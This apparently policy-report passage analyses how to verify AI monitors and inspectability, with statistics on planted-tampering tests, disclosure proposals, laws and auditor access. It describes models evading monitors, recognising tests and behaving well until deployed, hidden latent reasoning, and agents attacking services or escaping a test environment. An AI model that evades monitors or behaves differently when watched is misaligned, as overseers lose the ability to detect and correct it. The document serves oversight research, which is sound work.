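If a monitor catches a share *p* of planted problems, and the tests are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95%, the developer needs a test that a monitor below that level would pass no more than 5% of the time:

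0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The developer therefore needs 59 tests with no misses. Showing that the monitor catches at least 99% requires 299 tests with no misses, using the same formula with 0.99 in place of 0.95.

A test that allows one miss has to include the chance of exactly one:

0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 93. A larger test gives a good monitor a better chance of passing, as the last column shows, without making it easier for a bad one to pass.

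| Misses allowed | Tests needed to show at least 95% | Chance that a monitor with a true rate of 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

With only 59 tests, a monitor that catches 99% of problems would fail the assessment almost half the time. A developer who expected this would be tempted to ignore a failing result, which is a good reason to plan 124 tests from the start.

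The developer has to choose the size of the test before seeing any results. Suppose the developer runs 59 tests, finds one miss, and adds 34 more to reach 93. Each plan is valid on its own, but a monitor with a true rate of exactly 95% now has two chances to pass. Its chance of passing is about 7.5%, when it should be at most 5%.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags no more than 4 of 1,000 ordinary runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the monitor's true false-alarm rate is below 1%. Ordinary runs are easy to collect, so this part of the test is easier to enlarge.

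All these figures assume independent tests. If the developer takes one planted problem and rewords it 58 times, a monitor that recognises the original will probably catch every version, and the 59 successes will provide little more evidence than one would.

### Why planted problems may not represent real ones

The calculation shows how well the monitor catches problems like the planted ones. Suppose 90% of the planted cases are crude and the monitor catches 99% of them. The other 10% are subtle, and it catches 60% of those. Overall it catches 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. If real tampering has the opposite mix, the same monitor catches only 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.9%. More tests with the same mix of planted cases wouldn't reveal the difference.

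Real cases will probably be harder to catch than planted ones. A model trying to avoid detection will choose methods it predicts the monitor will miss, while people tend to plant the kinds of problems they already know. Researchers often plant a problem by telling the model to misbehave, and the model may discuss that instruction in its reasoning, which makes it easier to catch than a model acting on its own. A model might also recognise the test and behave well until it is in real use. Finally, monitors can do much worse on unfamiliar problems, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did.

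A developer can reduce the problem by having several teams plant cases without seeing one another's work, and by saving at least one kind of tampering for the release test. Staff should also add real incidents to the collection as they find them, although these will include only the kinds that somebody detected. Reporting the detection rate for each kind separately prevents easy cases from hiding a weakness on hard ones, but it requires more tests. Showing a rate of at least 95% for each of five kinds, with 95% confidence for each, takes 5 × 59 = 295 tests with no misses.

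The developer should word the claim in the safety case narrowly. A monitor may catch at least 95% of tampering of five specified kinds without catching at least 95% of all tampering, so the claim should name the kinds it covers.

### Objections to early requirements

A developer who knows the measure years in advance has time to optimise for it. Engineers could meet a depth limit by moving the hidden computation into thousands of agents that work in parallel, or they could tune the model on the planted cases until it passed. Training could also unintentionally select for models that pass. Using several measures that fail in different ways makes the requirement harder to game. A model trained to pass the familiar cases may still do badly on new ones. The architecture check covers the form of the agents' messages as well as the depth of each model. The requirement should also state what each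 proxy stands for, so that reviewers can reject a design that meets the number without serving the requirement's purpose.

An early requirement may also turn out to be wrong. OpenAI wrote most of its first Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its risk thresholds, in December 2023. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company has since acknowledged that this version is obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI, because the attempt immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. This is a good reason not to fix every detail early. But in three years people will probably still want to know whether an agent tampered with its logs, and they will need the transcripts to find out. The fields that specify the monitoring model and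 the threshold are much more likely to need revision.

A structural limit might exclude a design that is easier to inspect than it looks. For example, a limit of twice the depth of ordinary Gemma 4 would have excluded DiffusionGemma before anyone could show that its intermediate steps were largely readable. The developer can allow exceptions, much as the US nuclear regulator can authorise alternatives to its rules. To get one, a team would have to show on a pilot that inspectors can answer the same question at least as well as they could with the conventional design. Training and testing the pilot would delay a good design, but without the possibility of an exception, the engineers who have to follow the limit would probably stop supporting it.

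The objection about capability is harder to answer, because some requirements do reduce it. The full-bandwidth transformer, which passes hidden states along with its tokens, needed less training data in small models. If those savings held at larger scale, a developer who ruled out the design might have to pay for 50% more training, which would add about $84 million to a $167 million run, though the real figure could be very different. OpenAI proposes shared standards because, it argues, a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Without such standards, the developer has to decide whether the model's use justifies the lost capability. It probably does for an agent that can change its own company's security settings, but may not for a model that only translates menus.

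Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises proposals to halt a company's development whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, so companies would probably carry on as before, but with the reviewers' approval. He also thinks that blocking only dangerous deployments acts too late, and that thieves could steal a company's methods even if it never released the model.

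Requirements that begin before training partly answer the complaint about lateness, since they can stop a design before anyone builds it. It is also easier to judge whether a monitor missed three cases out of 124 than whether a whole system is safe. But this precision could make approval more convincing than it should be. A model can pass every check in the example and still be dangerous in ways unrelated to tampering, and a depth limit doesn't address theft. Westover's preferred stopgap is to restrict the use of AI in AI research, for instance by barring models made in the last six months, and a government could do that whether or not developers adopt inspectability requirements.

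### Revising a requirement without excusing a failure

The developer needs some way to change the requirement, since it will eventually become useless otherwise, but a requirement that can be changed at any time doesn't constrain anything. Changes are most suspicious after a failed test, when someone may argue that the planted cases were unrealistic or that 95% was always too strict. These criticisms may be correct, but they are suspect because nobody made them while the model was expected to pass.

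Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's updated framework that year included the sentence "we may adjust our requirements", which applied if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's release may change how much risk a company is willing to accept, but it doesn't make the company's own model any easier to inspect. If the company decides to go ahead with a model that fails the inspectability requirement, it should leave the threshold unchanged and record the failure. Later readers of the safety case will then know that the company accepted a risk, and won't think the model passed.

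Some rules for revision can be agreed before training:

1. Anyone may propose a stricter requirement at any time, and it can apply to the current model.
2. A looser requirement applies only to models whose training has not begun.
3. A proposal to loosen a requirement must explain what new evidence justifies it and which claims in the safety case it weakens.
4. The failed result stays in the safety case, along with the old threshold.
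5. After a repair, the developer tests the model on cases that nobody has used before.

The rule about looser requirements will sometimes block a model because of a mistake in the test. If the planted cases contained an error, for example, the developer should be able to correct it. To prevent biased corrections, reviewers who haven't seen the results could decide which cases are faulty, applying the same standard to cases the monitor caught and cases it missed. OpenAI's dissent report could serve a similar purpose if its author had to examine every change to the requirement since training began.

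Repeated testing can make a threshold easier to pass even if nobody changes it. A monitor that catches 95% of problems has about a 5% chance of passing 59 tests without a miss. If the developer makes ten slightly different versions of the model, tests each one on new cases and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance or make each new attempt harder to pass. Limiting the chance of passing by luck to 0.5% per attempt keeps the total chance over ten attempts below 5%, but each attempt then needs 104 tests without a miss.

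## Who checks that the requirement was set and kept

A limit on the number of attempts works only if someone counts them. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and mentions only the one that passed, outsiders see a single success. Outsiders also usually depend on the developer to disclose a model's architecture. The public heard that GPT-6 Astra might loop its layers only because, as Marcus noted in *Red Alert* (2026), a news outlet got a scoop.

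A developer that keeps a strict requirement may also lose money to rivals that don't. Suppose two developers can each keep a conventional design or switch to a somewhat more capable one that reasons silently. The figures below are invented yearly profits in billions of dollars.

| | B keeps the conventional design | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the conventional design | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 12 |
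| A switches | A 12, B 7 | A 9, B 9 |

A and B each earn more by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and earn 9, although they could have had 10 each. If they agree to hold back, either can still gain 2 by switching secretly. If a verifier catches secret switching with probability *p*, and the other developer then switches too, the cheater's expected profit is 12 − 3*p*, which is below 10 only if *p* is more than two-thirds. An agreement therefore needs fairly reliable verification.

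The agreement also depends on companies being worse off when all their models are hard to inspect. If each earned 11 after both had switched to a design that is hard to inspect, neither would want the agreement, and only a law or public pressure would keep them to the conventional design.

### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to do three things:

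1. Report regularly on how much latent reasoning and hidden communication their architectures allow, and have a third party verify the reports.
2. Share evidence about how monitorable their models are, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments.
3. Publish a policy on architectures that could make models harder to monitor, including how the company will trade performance against monitorability.

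The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, even if the company never planned to release it. They would probably have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. Redwood Research says the reports should include prototypes because public knowledge of monitorability has to keep up with research on new designs, and because a company can abandon a bad design more easily at an early stage.

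Companies would report opaque serial depth for their typical models and for the deepest model in use. The maximum matters because a company with nine ordinary models and one that is fifty times as deep could truthfully report an ordinary median. Companies would also report whether their agents use vectors to exchange messages or store memories, since depth measurements can miss this.

Another option is to compare a model's capability without a chain of thought to its overall capability. Suppose that in past models, the score without a chain of thought rose 5 points when the overall score rose 10. If a new training method raises the overall score by 10 points but the score without a chain of thought by 8, silent reasoning has grown faster than expected from the trend. This comparison would also catch changes that don't affect depth, such as the pretraining improvements OpenAI studied.

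The policy bears most directly on decisions made before training. It would state which designs the company considers risky and what test results would clear them. Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes into such designs, so outsiders could see a shift toward them before a large model existed. The proposal doesn't set a maximum depth. A company could comply fully and still build a model that nobody can monitor, but it would have to do so openly.

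### Checking a design without seeing it

Redwood Research thinks a third party could verify these reports without seeing any architecture. The company would publish how it calculates depth and apply the same method to open-weight models, so anyone could check the method on a known design. The verifier would then interview employees about the secret models, who would also have a way to tell the verifier if the company's report was false.

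Relying on employees to speak up works best when many of them know the truth. If 50 engineers know that a report is false and each has an independent 5% chance of saying so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If only five know, it is 23%. Real employees have the same managers and often own stock in the company, so their decisions aren't independent and these figures are probably too high. A small team with a secret prototype would be the hardest to check.

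Interviews are also better at catching lies than mistakes. Anthropic's training code exposed the reasoning of several models to graders before the company noticed, and employees asked about it during that time would have honestly denied it. A verifier could reduce this problem by watching staff run a depth calculator on the code that launches the training run. The verifier would see only the result, but it would be calculated from the actual design instead of relying on someone's memory.

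### What the industry has offered

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief, which predates the dispute over Astra, recommends that developers publish monitorability tests, avoid training chains of thought to look nice, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long tasks, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. The industry's own association took a significant step by advising against latent reasoning, even if only until interpretability methods give similar insight.

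Two of the norms begin with "all else equal", and the brief says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Its example of a change to reject is an easy case, in which a model becomes slightly more capable and its reasoning much less legible. A company under competitive pressure is more likely to face a change that offers a large gain in capability, and the brief doesn't say how large a gain would justify the loss of legibility.

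The Forum also declines to recommend that developers publish their models' internal chains of thought, because public attention could push developers to tidy up the text. This is compatible with Redwood Research's proposal, in which outside experts see the raw results and the public sees a redacted report.

By November, OpenAI was asking for limits that all developers would share. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The first of the two principles Downes quotes from it calls for "evolving limits" on this gap in capability. The limits would change as confidence in safety improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

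OpenAI suggests using perplexity, among other tests, to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Developers would not cross the first limit until their monitoring had reached a concrete milestone. To start the process, Pachocki (2026) published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

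OpenAI's proposal lacks a threshold and a pass mark. It also doesn't name an outside verifier or specify who could order a pause. Each company would measure perplexity on its own private code. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that this makes the companies' figures impossible to compare.

A neutral body could hold a secret test set for everyone, but it would also have to correct for how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average four characters, while a second has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average five. The second model is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token, because its loss per character is 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the first.

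Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to expand RL instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. More RL could also give models more control over what they write, so a limit on perplexity alone could protect monitorability in one way and weaken it in another.

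| | Redwood Research | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Disclosure of architecture, evidence and policy | Four norms for developers | Shared thresholds, with monitorability as the first check |
| Models covered | All near the frontier, including prototypes | Frontier models, with results in model cards where appropriate | Any that would cross a threshold |
| Who checks | Third parties | No outside checker | Not specified |
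| Main weakness | No limit on what a company may build | Other goals can override the norms | No threshold or pass mark yet |

Redwood Research's proposal would be the easiest to adopt now, because a company can report a depth before anyone agrees on a limit. It would also supply some of the data that OpenAI's proposal needs, since nobody can choose a sensible pass mark for monitorability without results from many models.

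### What the law requires

All three proposals are voluntary. In *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and Google's Gemini had broken out of a third-party test environment and hacked several companies.

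After an attack of this kind, investigators need to know whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or knew it was breaking them, and whether the developer could have seen the attack coming. If the model is readable, they can look for the answers in its reasoning. The developer of an unreadable model can truthfully say that its staff had no warning. If the law holds companies responsible only for dangers they knew about, they have an incentive to build models they can't read. A duty to keep models inspectable would remove that incentive.

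The EU's AI Act requires more than most laws, but it does not require developers to design models that can be inspected. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and to give this documentation to the authorities on request. A developer could therefore still adopt latent reasoning, but would have to record why.

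Article 55 places further duties on developers of the most powerful models, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out a way to meet them. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the Code calls for developers to run state-of-the-art evaluations of several risks, including loss of control, to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that under the Code, developers file the reporting on monitorability that researchers asked for in 2025 with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

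At least one EU duty can apply before training. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, which the developer may know while still planning the training run. But the notice covers the amount of computing, not how anyone will inspect the model. The evaluations require a model, so they can't begin before the first checkpoint.

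California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. Companies must disclose the evidence behind their practices, and the report the law requires on a new model is due by the time the company releases the model.

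In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI verifiers and auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations. According to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the organisations must have enough technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks, and they make recommendations about the risks they find. AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

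That definition limits what an auditor can enforce. No California law sets a maximum depth or a minimum detection rate, so an auditor can't fail a company for not meeting one. But a company could include an inspectability requirement in the safety practices it publishes under SB 53. Auditors would then have a specific promise to check, and anyone could see if the company later weakened it.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July, goes further in one respect by requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). But yearly audits don't follow the schedule of training runs. If a company chose a new architecture the month after an audit, the model might already be built by the time of the next one.

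None of these laws requires a developer to decide before training how people will inspect the model. The closest they come is requiring a record of the design and a published statement of safety practices, which will cover inspection only if the developer has thought about it.

### What outside auditors need to see

Even a well-designed audit can fail if the auditor can only send the model prompts. Apollo Research's main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. When researchers removed speculation about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such speculation lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who can't edit the reasoning can't run this test and may mistake good behaviour in a test for good behaviour in general.

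Reading the reasoning is not always enough either. Anthropic's internal tools found signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, but the model wrote about it at a rate of 0.8%. An auditor who had only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo Research therefore asks for the raw chain of thought, the activations, the right to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside auditors should be able to do the same. In general, they should have the same access the company's staff had, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo Research evaluates models for a living, so it has an interest in wider access, but its experimental evidence supports the request. The EU's Code already says that a developer's own evaluators should have the chain of thought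 and, where appropriate, activations. Apollo Research wants official guidance to specify that outside evaluators should have equally deep access.

OpenAI has begun to provide some of this. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering them checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far.

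Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

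This last condition would weaken verification by interview. If an engineer told a verifier who had never seen the design that a prototype was ten times as deep as the company had reported, the company could keep the figure out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers would learn only that a confirmation was missing. Verifiers who rely on interviews need either an exception to this rule or some direct access to the code.

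Independence is another concern. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. This delay is normal and sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit. It makes less sense for an architecture that limits inspection, because the company can't repair it in a few weeks and the public gains nothing from waiting.

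### Trade secrets, security and acting too early

Companies spend heavily on new architectures and don't want to give them away. Redwood Research concedes that its reports would reveal some intellectual property but considers the public interest stronger. How much a report reveals depends on how detailed it is. A depth twice that of a public model could come from looping, more layers or a different kind of attention, so a rival couldn't copy the design from that figure alone. A verified report could contain the same sort of figure that Pachocki gave for Astra, and an outsider would vouch for it. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but he published it because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

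The security objection is stronger, because people with access to a model's weights or internals could steal them or lose them to an attacker. Apollo Research replies that auditors could work in isolated environments under the company's protection, though it leaves the technical details to future research. Companies can also give auditors only the access each question requires. Auditors can verify a model's depth without its weights, but they need its activations to test whether it hides its awareness of a test. An environment for that kind of test takes time to build, so a company that waits until a model is finished may have no safe way to give auditors access.

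If a published report describes exactly what a monitor misses, later models may learn this from their training data. The remedy is to publish the detection rates and give the examples only to the auditors.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws because national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua reports that the alliance was concerned California would create a separate regime and further fragment the rules. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for national requirements. The Carnegie report describes a dilemma about timing, in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It favours laws that produce evidence for later policy.

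This is a good answer for disclosure. If opaque serial depth turned out to be a poor measure, a law requiring companies to report it would have wasted some effort but also produced the data to show this. It is less convincing for a legal maximum, because a banned design, unlike DiffusionGemma, would never produce the evidence that could justify allowing it. Lawmakers would do better to require companies to publish their own limits and report whether they kept them, at least until there are enough results to show where a common limit should be.
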